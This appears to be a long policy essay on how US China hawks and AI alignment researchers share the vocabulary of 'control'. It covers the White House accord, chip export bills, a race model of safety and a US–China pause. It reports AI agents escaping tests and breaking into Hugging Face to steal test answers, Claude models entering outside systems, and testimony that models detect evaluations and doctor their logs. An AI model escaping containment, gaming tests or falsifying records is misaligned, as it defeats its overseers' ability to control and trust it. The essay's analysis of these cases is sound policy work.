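On the day of the order, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is about present models despite its title, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. It comes closer to the alignment researchers' concerns than most of what the administration had published before.

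*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in training and in use, and should make sure models don't hack or enter computer systems "in unintended ways". An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor should check again. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

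The part about hacking followed a series of disclosures by AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from tests and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. In these cases, the companies still had their models and no rival had taken anything.

"Controls" here comes from accounting. A bank has internal controls so that no clerk can both approve a payment and send it, and auditors check that staff follow them. A company can follow all such procedures without being able to direct its model. An auditor might find that staff had read every alert from a monitoring system, even if the model had learned to avoid triggering alerts. The accord's reference to alignment should lead auditors to look further, but how far depends on the standards they apply.

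The companies will largely write those standards. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

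Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with standards for the controls and reviews by their boards to follow in January. Those standards will be the first real sign of what the signatories meant by "alignment", which could range from politeness to a model's willingness to be shut down.

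### Which texts make a reader choose?

The table applies the two cases to each text.

| Text | Who is to control what | An obedient model stolen by China | A model that escapes its own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's 2024 plan | Government licenses developers, who control models | Weaponization | Loss of control |
| The commission's 2024 recommendation | America acquires AGI first | Defeats the purpose | Not mentioned |
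| *Superintelligence Strategy* | States stop each other's bids for dominance | A danger | A danger, and a reason for sabotage |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department tests developers' models | Possible weaponization by an adversary | Loss of control, even without damage |
| SB 53 | Developers control models and report failures to the state | Reportable if someone is hurt | Reportable if someone is hurt, or in some cases of deception |
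| EU code | Companies make sure that people can direct and stop models | A security failure | Loss of control |
| AI Action Plan | Government restricts chips, and researchers learn to steer models | A security failure | A research problem |
| White House accord | Companies monitor their own models | Outside the four layers Mascellino describes | A failure that the controls should detect |

The September order isn't in the table because it gives nobody control of anything.

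In SB 53, the European code, Gladstone's plan and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, "loss of control" can only have the researchers' meaning. Gladstone's plan and the bill also use a different term for what the hawks fear. In the commission's recommendation, "control" can only have the hawks' meaning. Readers of the Action Plan have to work out which meaning applies each time the word appears, though this is usually easy.

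*Superintelligence Strategy* deliberately allows both meanings because its policy works with either. The accord is more ambiguous than it seems. A hawk can read it as American companies policing themselves without a regulator to slow them down, and an alignment researcher can read it as the first promise by all six to check whether their models obey. An auditor who finds a capable but disobedient model in January will have to report it to the company's directors, but nothing in the four layers requires the directors to stop using it.

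## Are the two dangers connected in fact?

A rival's gains in AI, and the fear of them, can both make people more likely to lose control of AI systems. A thief may run a stolen model carelessly, a rival may lose control of a system that then does damage in other countries, and a country afraid of falling behind may cut its testing short. Some of the security measures that keep spies out of a laboratory could also stop a model from escaping. So hawks and alignment researchers share words partly because the dangers they worry about overlap. But each of these connections holds only in some circumstances, and fear of losing the race gives hawks a reason to oppose the delays that researchers want.

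### Stolen models without safeguards

A company that runs its own model guards against harmful use by training the model to refuse some requests, filtering questions and answers, and closing suspicious accounts. Someone who copies the weights escapes the filters and account monitoring, and can retrain the copy until it stops refusing. If the copy started to act on its own, the company couldn't switch it off.

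Theft of a model leads to loss of control if the thieves can't manage it. This is harder for them than for the developer because they have reason to hurry and have only the model file, without the developer's months of test results or knowledge of some of the flaws in its behavior.

Stealing a model doesn't by itself make it disobey instructions. A competent intelligence agency might keep it on isolated machines and direct it without trouble.

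People also don't need to steal a capable model to run it without safeguards. They can download Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of Kyle Chan's (2026) podcast *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, and retrain it as they like. Chan Ho-him (2026) reports in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants America to develop more open-source models to counter China. That might win customers abroad, but if the models were powerful, America would be giving away the kind of technology that security at its closed laboratories is meant to protect.

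Distillation also gets around the security protecting a model's weights, because a laboratory that distils a model never touches them. That laboratory then decides which safeguards to add to its own model. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called distillation standard industry behaviour.

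### A rival's runaway system

At the June 2025 hearing, Tokuda asked whether a loss of control in one country could hurt all the others. Chinese officials have begun to ask something similar about America. In September 2026, when OpenAI admitted that thousands of its agents had got out of a test, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control", according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. China has had smaller scares too. Alibaba disclosed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being told to.

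If an American AI accident concerns Beijing, a Chinese one also concerns Washington, which gives hawks a selfish reason to want Chinese laboratories to control their systems. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that America has a security interest in making the race safer even if it doesn't trust China, share its best models or slow down.

But the claim that one country's runaway system would do grave harm in another is still only a forecast. Many failures would affect only the country where they happened. If a Chinese missile system misfired on its own test range, China would suffer most of the damage, and some hawks might welcome that.

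Hawks and alignment researchers who agree about the danger may still disagree about the remedy. An alignment researcher might want to give Chinese engineers better methods for supervising AI. A hawk would object that an army can make more use of a system it can supervise, and would prefer to keep China from building the system. Chinese officials, in turn, regard America as the main source of danger and suspect that talk of safety is a pretext for preserving the American lead.

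### Locks for thieves and for models

A laboratory can protect its model's weights by limiting who may open the files, keeping the machines off the public internet and capping how much data leaves the building. The weights of a leading model make a very large file, so a cap on outgoing data would slow down both a spy stealing them and a model copying itself out. The security rules in the European code of practice cover both threats.

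A model has access that most thieves lack. Staff give it passwords, let it run code and may even ask it to maintain the security software. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* opens with OpenAI's admission that two of its models had escaped from their testing environment. A model can "escape" in this sense while its weights stay on the company's machines, because it only needs a way to send commands outside. Mythos 5 reached a stranger's software project from a British test this way, and monitoring for a single very large file transfer would not have detected it.

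Locks also can't stop a model from sabotaging work inside the laboratory. An off switch might, but it wouldn't stop a thief who already had a copy of the model from using it.

### A model of the race

Dario Amodei wrote in 2017, four years before co-founding Anthropic, that technology races "can raise the risk of safety catastrophes". The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* lists the line among its sources. The likely reason is that testing takes time and a competitor may not wait. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how large the effect would be under some simple assumptions.

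In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

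A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 minus "enmity", which measures how bad it is for a rival to win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity represents the hawks' fear of a working AI in the wrong hands, and disaster represents what alignment researchers fear.

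Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Enmity is 1, so a win by the leader is worth nothing to the follower. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can overtake it by choosing a little under 0.3. The follower takes that risk because it would have almost a 30% chance of success. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, because the follower would then have to go below zero to get ahead. The leader then wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster.

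Now suppose enmity is 0.4, so the leader's success is worth 0.6 to the follower. If the leader again chooses a safety level of 0.5, letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, to the follower. Overtaking is worth just under 0.3, so the follower has no reason to try. The leader can keep its safety at 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

The same comparison gives the general rule. If the leader's safety is *s*, its lead is *d* and enmity is *e*, overtaking is worth almost *s* − *d* to the follower and holding back is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower does better by overtaking if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

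A hawk can use this rule to defend export controls. If the controls widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity stayed at 0.4, the leader's safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The rule also connects theft to the researchers' fear. If spies halved the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.25, even if the spies could control everything they stole.

An alignment researcher can use the same rule to argue for better relations with China. Export controls may also increase enmity. If they widened the lead to 0.3 but raised enmity to 0.6, safety would still be 0.5. If enmity rose to 0.75, safety would fall to 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation above depends on the follower's enmity. While America leads, the pressure on American laboratories therefore depends on how much Beijing fears an American victory.

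### Does secrecy help?

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be safer when they know less. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 52% |
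| Everyone's capability | 67% | 35% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that might already be far ahead has less reason to gamble. Ordinary secrecy, in which a team knows its own strength and hides it from rivals, is much less safe, and with an enmity of 0.4 it is more dangerous than openness. A team that knows it is weak but doesn't know its rival's strength takes risks in the hope that the rival is weaker still. If capability counts for more than risk-taking, hiding capability can be safer than publishing it, so the model gives no general rule for or against secrecy.

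More competitors usually make matters worse. Under full enmity and open information, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, a team can be completely safe if it is willing to go slowly enough. But alignment researchers doubt that anyone yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, however slowly they go. If the highest achievable safety level were 0.6, a lead big enough for 0.9 in the model would make a team no safer than a lead big enough for 0.6.

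The model also assumes that every team knows the odds of disaster and cares about them. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, relays a Reuters report that President Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who talk about things that won't happen. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to use a lead to take precautions. This seriously weakens the hawks' use of the model, because a bigger lead only gives America the chance to be careful.

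Safety doesn't always slow teams down, either. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a forum page about the paper, suggested that teams need some safety to be effective in the real world. Clark made a similar point to Congress, saying that airbags sell cars. Also, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in the model, but in reality the system that finishes second could still escape.

Finally, American companies also compete with each other. A company that is a year ahead of every Chinese laboratory could still be only a week ahead of a rival in San Francisco, and would feel much the same pressure if China stopped competing. The reference page *AI race* notes that a race between governments could also make war between great powers more likely, a danger that a race between companies may not add and that the model doesn't count.

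So the model explains why sensible teams might neglect safety, but it isn't evidence that any laboratory has. There is better evidence about governments. According to Chan Ho-him, Trump has warned that attempts to regulate AI would help China. The race has therefore given the White House a reason to reject rules such as compulsory testing. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether fear of China has led companies to shorten the tests they choose to run.

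### Vance on a pause

In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Vice President JD Vance gave the hawks' main argument against stopping. Douthat asked whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be "getting out of control in some way". Vance said he didn't know. He asked whether the People's Republic of China (PRC) would carry on if the US paused, and whether Americans would then end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

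When Douthat asked about AI that nobody controlled, Vance answered by talking about Chinese-controlled AI. But if the American system was getting out of control, a Chinese system built in much the same way might also get out of control, and Beijing then couldn't use it to enslave anyone.

But Vance also said he was worried about AI, including a future in which "there is no cybersecurity". He had read a paper by Daniel Kokotajlo, the guest in Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Kokotajlo forecast that AI could dominate the world as early as 2027. Vance thought the American government wasn't equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and hoped that Pope Leo would.

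The case against a one-sided pause is stronger than Vance had time to make it. America would certainly lose time by pausing, to guard against an uncertain danger. According to The Blaze, Vance told Glenn Beck that America was "probably 12 months, maybe two years ahead" in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent, and might never regain its edge if China caught up. A year's pause could use up that lead. A shorter one would keep America in front, but officials would have to guess how long the lead was and which model was dangerous. Beijing could also promise to stop and carry on in secret.

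Alignment researchers have their own reason to worry about a one-sided pause. If American laboratories are more careful than Chinese ones, a pause would leave the most dangerous work to the less careful side.

In the race model, whether America should pause alone can depend on the level of enmity, though Armstrong and colleagues don't work out this case. Suppose there are only two teams, and America leads by 0.2 but visibly drops out. China, with nobody left to race, takes every precaution and succeeds. With an enmity of 0.4, America gets a payoff of 0.6, more than the 0.5 it would expect from racing. With an enmity of 1, it gets nothing, but would expect 0.2 from racing. Vance's word "enslaved" suggests an enmity close to 1, and someone who believes that should reject a one-sided pause even if racing carries an 80% risk of disaster.

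To justify an American pause, people who see less enmity between America and China still have to believe that China would use the extra time to be careful. If China carried on as recklessly as America would have, pausing would gain America nothing.

### Can anybody win?

Beall replied to the hawks that nobody could win the superintelligence race. *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece in the Bangor Daily News, has the same idea in its title. If a system obeys nobody, building it first gives a country no power over anyone and only means that the disaster starts there.

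Chen, writing in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, also quotes an expert who says no winner can escape AI's risks. That could be true even though the newspaper has an obvious interest in persuading Americans to slow down.

The reply is correct about a system that is beyond control, but nobody can tell in advance whether a given system will be. A hawk who puts the chance of losing control at 5% will see a 95% chance of a valuable victory. The reply also doesn't justify stopping alone, since an uncontrolled Chinese system would be just as bad for Americans as an uncontrolled American one. It is a better argument for both countries to stop together.

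Supporters and opponents of a pause often fail to distinguish a pause by America alone from one agreed with China. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that America and China agree on a red line that would start a pause and on conditions for ending it. The opponent protests, "I feel like you're not listening to me at all!" and keeps objecting as if America would stop alone. The satire favours the supporter, but the opponent fairly asks what would happen if one side cheated.

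The technology executive Alvin Graylin rejects the claim that "if we slow down, China won't", calling it a misunderstanding and "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement, which suggests some Chinese interest in limits. But Chinese laboratories are as focused on superintelligence as American ones, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, so Graylin's confidence seems excessive.

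A joint pause would need some way to check compliance. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional slowdown. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that a deal between Trump and Xi would be "like a one-page document". A document that short could record a promise, but inspectors would need to know which data centres to visit and what to look for. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing, guesses that a pause would be bad if it were patchily enforced, had no effect on chips or algorithms, and stood a good chance of being overturned by the next president. Safety-minded people can therefore oppose a weak pause without sharing the hawks' view of China.

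### Which policies help with which danger?

In a single essay in September 2026, Amodei called for a global slowdown, cooperation with China and tighter limits on China's access to chips. He wanted to block sales of chipmaking equipment and crack down on smuggling, distillation and the use of remote data centres. Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to Chan Ho-him.

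In terms of the race model, Amodei wanted to widen the lead and then use it to work on safety. The plan is consistent, but China's reaction shows how limits on chips could make cooperation harder to get. China has often asked America to relax its chip controls before it would talk about AI. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that an adviser to the Chinese government said this condition may no longer be necessary, because Chinese laboratories have released so many impressive models since April. If so, chip limits are now less of an obstacle to talks. But the laboratories did this with an estimated seventh of America's computing power, so the limits may also be giving America a smaller lead than hawks hoped.

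Faster training mainly serves the hawks' aim, though some alignment researchers want stronger models to experiment on. Guarding weights causes the least conflict between the groups. Companies that guard their weights are often secretive about other things too, but a company can lock up its weights and still publish its test results. If it also hides the results, rivals learn less, but people outside the company are less likely to notice if the model is misbehaving.

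| Policy | For hawks worried about loss to a rival | For researchers worried about loss of control over the system |
|---|---|---|
| Chip limits | Support: they slow China down | Mixed: they may buy time for safety work, but can increase enmity |
| Guarding weights | Support: it stops theft | Support: it may stop a model from copying itself out |
| Testing before release | Mixed: it can find backdoors, but takes time | Support, if the tests look for resistance to control and a failure stops the release |
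| Faster training | Support: it protects the lead | Mostly oppose: it leaves less time to find faults |
| Secrecy | Support: rivals learn less | Mixed: it can slow copying, but outsiders can't check the system |
| A treaty with China | Oppose if it limits America and China can cheat | Support if inspectors can verify it and it covers the dangerous systems |

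## Have coalitions built on the shared words held?

China hawks and alignment researchers are still allies on chip export controls, but their alliance hasn't extended to slowing down American AI. In September 2026, weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had broken into another company, Democrats in Congress pressed for an agreement with China to pace AI development, and hardly any hawks joined them. A few hawks began to voice concern about American systems escaping their makers, but they usually wanted to hold the makers responsible rather than stop them.

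### When vague words help

People can agree for different reasons without making a mistake. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), pointed out that people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One person may want to protect a rare plant out of duty to nature and another because it might yield a medicine, and both can vote for the same law. Sunstein thought judges and citizens were often right to leave the deeper argument alone, because doing so saves time and lets people with very different beliefs live under the same rules.

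He distinguished this from "incompletely specified" agreements, in which people share a principle but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people still disagree about abortion. "America must not lose control of AI" is an agreement of this kind. A ban on selling a particular chip to China is much closer to the law about the plant.

In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg described how leaders sometimes choose a vague phrase on purpose, so that people with different aims can work under it. He called the result "unified diversity". The vagueness also protects the speaker, who can later deny having intended whatever went wrong.

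Both cases differ from a plain misunderstanding, in which nobody knows that the others mean something different, so nobody has prepared for when the difference matters. In Sunstein's case, everyone knows what the law will do and could hear the others' reasons without changing their vote. In Eisenberg's, at least the speaker knows that the phrase has more than one meaning.

Mark Beall let Representative Dusty Johnson turn a warning about superintelligence into "We have got to win". Beall may have found the mistake useful or may not have noticed it, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which.

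### The alliance for chip controls

At the June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, its chairman, John Moolenaar, promoted the Chip Security Act, a bill to require checks on where exported AI chips end up. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Beall also wanted tighter controls. The wider alliance joined hawks such as Senator Jim Banks and Representative Brian Mast with the Center for AI Safety, which had suggested turning the government's AI testers into export-control enforcers, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation.

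By the end of that year, the two sides were making nearly the same argument. Chhabra, who runs national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee on 2 December that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", meaning AI chips (Chhabra 2025). The witness from the FDD, the hawkish think tank, made the same point to the House six weeks later. The South China Morning Post reported that at a House hearing in April 2026, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, another think tank, called compute the "single most important input to winning".

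Their reasons can still differ. A hawk wants the lead for its own sake, while an alignment researcher may want it for the extra time it could provide, as the policy comparison in "Are the two dangers connected in fact?" explains. The Chip Security Act would serve both. A hawk wants to know where the chips are to catch smugglers, and a researcher might one day want the same information to check that China and America were both keeping a promise to slow down.

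Four bills show how far the alliance got.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China | The Senate passed it as part of its 2025 defence bill, and negotiators dropped it that December |
| Chip Security Act | Require checks on where exported chips are | Still a bill in June 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreign companies rent online | The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it was not yet law in June |
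| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress block sales of AI chips to China, as it can with arms | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 |

The coalition's measures won votes by wide margins but did not become law. Banks had sponsored the GAIN AI Act with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and both Microsoft and Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it. The main opponent was Nvidia, which makes most of the chips. Nvidia likened the bill to a Biden-era rule that the company blamed on science fiction about AI doom, so it had evidently noticed that the coalition included people worried about AI risk. In the same month that Congress dropped the bill, President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

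Hawks and researchers lost these fights to people who also wanted to beat China but thought the way to do so was to sell it American chips, not because they had fallen out with each other. In June 2026 senators of both parties were still discussing tighter controls with David Feith and other witnesses, and *US Senate Hearing Highlights AI Race With China, Bipartisan Concerns* (2026) calls their agreement rare. In November the Commerce Department issued a regulation that does some of what the Remote Access Security Act would do.

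Hawks have since turned against Nvidia. The House Select Committee on China's *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) announced that Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive, and the company's top lawyer had volunteered for interviews. In it, Moolenaar, Mast and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said they want to know what part the company played in Chinese access to its best chips, which they called a "potential breach of our national security". Volunteering for an interview isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

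The alliance has not yet faced its hardest test, which would be an offer to trade away the chip controls. If Beijing offered to let inspectors into its AI laboratories in return for American chips, many alignment researchers would be tempted, because they wanted the controls partly to make AI safer and inspections might do that better. Most hawks would refuse. The kind of agreement Sunstein describes lasts while the measure is the only option being considered, and it can break when someone offers something in exchange for dropping it. Beall may be one of the few people who would share both groups' reasons and find the choice difficult. He asked for tighter chip controls in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, then went to China in April 2026 to argue for talks.

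### Did alignment researchers supply the idea?

The Cairo Review essay that traces chip controls back to alignment circles also argues that the people most worried about AI safety have damaged it. It claims that they helped start the race they feared, and kept China out of any global system of safety rules, by treating chips as a chokepoint and China as the target.

Some of the essay's evidence is good. It quotes a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, which proposes that democracies gain an advantage partly by "blocking or delaying adversaries' access" to chips and chipmaking equipment. Hawks evidently didn't have to push Anthropic into this position. The essay also names two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who were prominent in effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of human extinction seriously. Moskovitz also co-founded Open Philanthropy.

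The evidence about where the idea began is weaker. The essay says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom "indirectly seeded" it, but in the passage it quotes, Bostrom thought a small group was more likely to pull ahead through an algorithmic breakthrough than by controlling most of the world's computing power. The essay also describes a separate source, Washington foreign-policy officials' interest in "choke point technologies." Those officials didn't need to get the idea from alignment researchers. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China and had cut off the Chinese company Huawei from chips made with American technology.

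Researchers could also accept the charge and answer that the idea is sound regardless of who came up with it. A government can count chips, trace them and find the few factories that make them, whereas algorithms spread in published papers and in people's heads. Anyone who wants to govern AI will therefore end up considering chips, whether to hold China back or to verify a treaty with it.

On keeping China out, the essay predicted in 2025 that American policy would "continue to preclude" progress on international safety rules. In September 2026 the two governments held AI talks while the chip controls stayed in place. The talks have produced little so far and might have come sooner without the controls, but the controls did not prevent them. The charge about focus holds up best, because researchers who began by worrying about misuse by anyone helped build a policy that targets one country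 and does nothing to restrain American laboratories.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

By early August 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that agents in one of its tests had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were trying to steal the answers to the test, which measured how well they could exploit weaknesses in software the testers had chosen. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet entirely.

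Legis1, a service that covers Congress, describes two experimental models that acted without human direction. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, puts the number of agents at about a thousand. Both counts can be right because a company can run many copies of a model at once.

For an alignment researcher, this was close to a textbook failure of control, because the system did something its makers had tried to prevent and no rival gained anything. But a hawk could still have connected it to China, for example by taking it as a sign that American models had become so powerful that their weights needed guarding.

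Leah Siskind studies how America's enemies use AI, and works at the FDD, whose witness had talked in January of winning an "arms race". She responded on 7 August in The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026). The break-in alarmed her, and she asked what would have happened if the agents had hacked a bank or a medical laboratory. But she objected to the way AI companies describe such events, as if the escape had happened to them. "AI models are not forces of nature," she wrote. She argued that somebody at OpenAI had turned down the models' safety limits for the test, and that people had also designed the sealed environment and given the agents the tool that let them reach the internet.

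Siskind was equally critical of Anthropic, which had warned in June that its models were close to improving themselves without people and called for a temporary global pause. She compared AI executives to a Chicken Little who also makes the acorns. The essay's subheading is a call for stronger federal oversight.

Siskind has taken up the researchers' subject but not their explanation. In her account, better human choices would have prevented the machine's escape. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, stressed that the agents knew the attack was outside their task and did it anyway. They had also had some alignment training and had scored reasonably well on alignment tests. If so, better containment would have stopped this escape, but nobody could have told from the test scores how badly it was needed.

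The two explanations are compatible, since OpenAI could have made careless choices about a model whose behaviour it didn't understand. Both also support federal oversight, because an inspector could look at the test environment and the model. Oversight may therefore be a second case of Sunstein's kind of agreement, this time about American companies. That agreement would be harder to maintain if an inspector found the test environment secure but the model still untrustworthy. Kokotajlo's argument would then give a strong reason to hold the model back, while Siskind's would give no reason to do so.

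### Asking China to slow down too

By September the heads of several AI companies were calling for the industry to "pace the frontier". The phrase is a good example of what Eisenberg described, because it can mean either slowing down or going forward at a sensible speed, which every company believes it is already doing. Kokotajlo said that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to pace the frontier, but that none of them had meaningfully done it yet. If they were serious, he said, progress towards automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI would visibly slow.

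In a paper written before Trump met Xi Jinping that month, the Center for American Progress said that keeping AI under control would take time, "not semiconductors, energy, or capital". An alliance formed to restrict semiconductors had no ready way to provide that time, and nearly all the politicians who took up the request were Democrats. On 18 September, House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) announced a letter from members of the House. A few days later, seventeen senators, all Democrats, asked Trump to seek common rules for testing advanced systems and to consider a mutual pause, as IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports. The Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' own announcement, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, used the milder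 phrase "guardrails and global standards".

Ro Khanna of California, who had become the senior Democrat on the House China committee, went furthest. On 23 September, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi, he convened a virtual hearing on a US–China agreement. According to the announcement in House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Press Releases*, the agreement would "responsibly pace" AI and deal with shared risks "like loss of control and misalignment". The same day all eleven Democrats on the committee urged Trump to make AI a central topic of the meeting.

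This used the researchers' vocabulary far more explicitly than anything the committee had heard in June 2025, but the committee as a whole had not adopted it. The House Select Committee on China's *Hearings*, the list kept by the Republican majority, has no entry for 23 September. Its latest entry is for a session on import controls a week earlier. A hearing called by the minority alone can publicise an idea, but it can't compel testimony or send a bill to the House.

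The committee's leaders, Khanna and Moolenaar, disagreed about slowing AI but kept working together on other China issues. In October they published a joint investigation of a stockbroker's links to China, and in November they asked the Air Force about changes to an institute that studies Chinese aerospace, according to House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Media*.

### Khanna's two kinds of question

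Khanna had asked three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, to join American laboratories in pacing frontier AI development. None replied by the 22 September deadline. A week later he wrote again, telling their executives that "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology," according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026).

In the letters, Khanna asked whether the companies were building systems that could improve themselves and what would keep people in control of them. He also asked about kill switches, whether the companies tested models on machines cut off from other networks, and whether they would let in independent inspectors.

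He also accused the companies of human rights abuses, censorship, support for China's armed forces and illicit distillation. In a separate letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, Khanna asked how well America could respond if someone lost control of an advanced system, and how well Xi and his party understood the danger. He also urged the spy agencies to build up their ability to watch China's leading AI laboratories. A hawk would welcome that for the secrets it might uncover, and an alignment researcher for the early warning it might give of an accident.

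Seven weeks earlier, his concerns had sounded different. In House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), he complained of gaps in the government's work on the "safety" of Chinese models, meaning that its testing centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in them. China's internet regulator also treats political content as a safety issue, though it wants models to produce the opposite content.

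Khanna has kept both concerns. In early December, at his latest hearing or on the eve of it, he was still warning that "whether we win or we lose, those risks could not be greater", as quoted in Prokerala's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs*. That is an unusual statement from a leader of the China committee, although he was talking about jobs and inequality as well as runaway machines. He is also a doubtful example of a hawk, because he wants diplomacy with Beijing and supports a treaty. His letters are therefore better evidence of where Democrats stand than of whether hawks have changed their minds.

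### Hawley's subcommittee

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is a better test. In January 2025 he introduced a bill that would have banned trade in AI technology with China in both directions, further than most hawks would go. On 30 September 2026, a day after Khanna's letters became public, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing at which Kokotajlo testified. Paul Ohm, a law professor, and Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, appeared alongside Kokotajlo.

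In his five-minute statement, Kokotajlo described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to reach superintelligence by getting AI to do AI research. He did not mention China. He estimated about a 50% chance that the companies would automate that research by the end of 2028. Their staff would then resemble the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AIs, he said, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on.

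He expected misalignment to become harder to notice. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so tests are becoming worse at predicting how they will behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes out, but he said this was becoming less reliable. Models are also getting better at hacking, and some have already tried to doctor the records of what they did.

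Kokotajlo asked for far more openness, complaining that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on its premises. He also wanted the government to move computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, the two companies use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggested cutting that to about 10%. The rest could go to safety research or to serving customers more cheaply.

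This proposal is cleverer than a pause because it would slow the part of the work he fears without switching off any chips. But he left out China, so he didn't address the hawks' usual objection. America's lead could shrink if Chinese laboratories kept using half of their chips for research.

Hawley's response was closer to Siskind's position. According to a viewer's comment under Kokotajlo's published statement, Hawley wanted the law to be clear about who pays when an AI company's products cause harm. Kokotajlo agreed that liability was necessary but thought it wasn't enough. Courts act after the damage, and a company that expects the biggest payoff in business history might risk having to pay damages.

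### What other Republicans said

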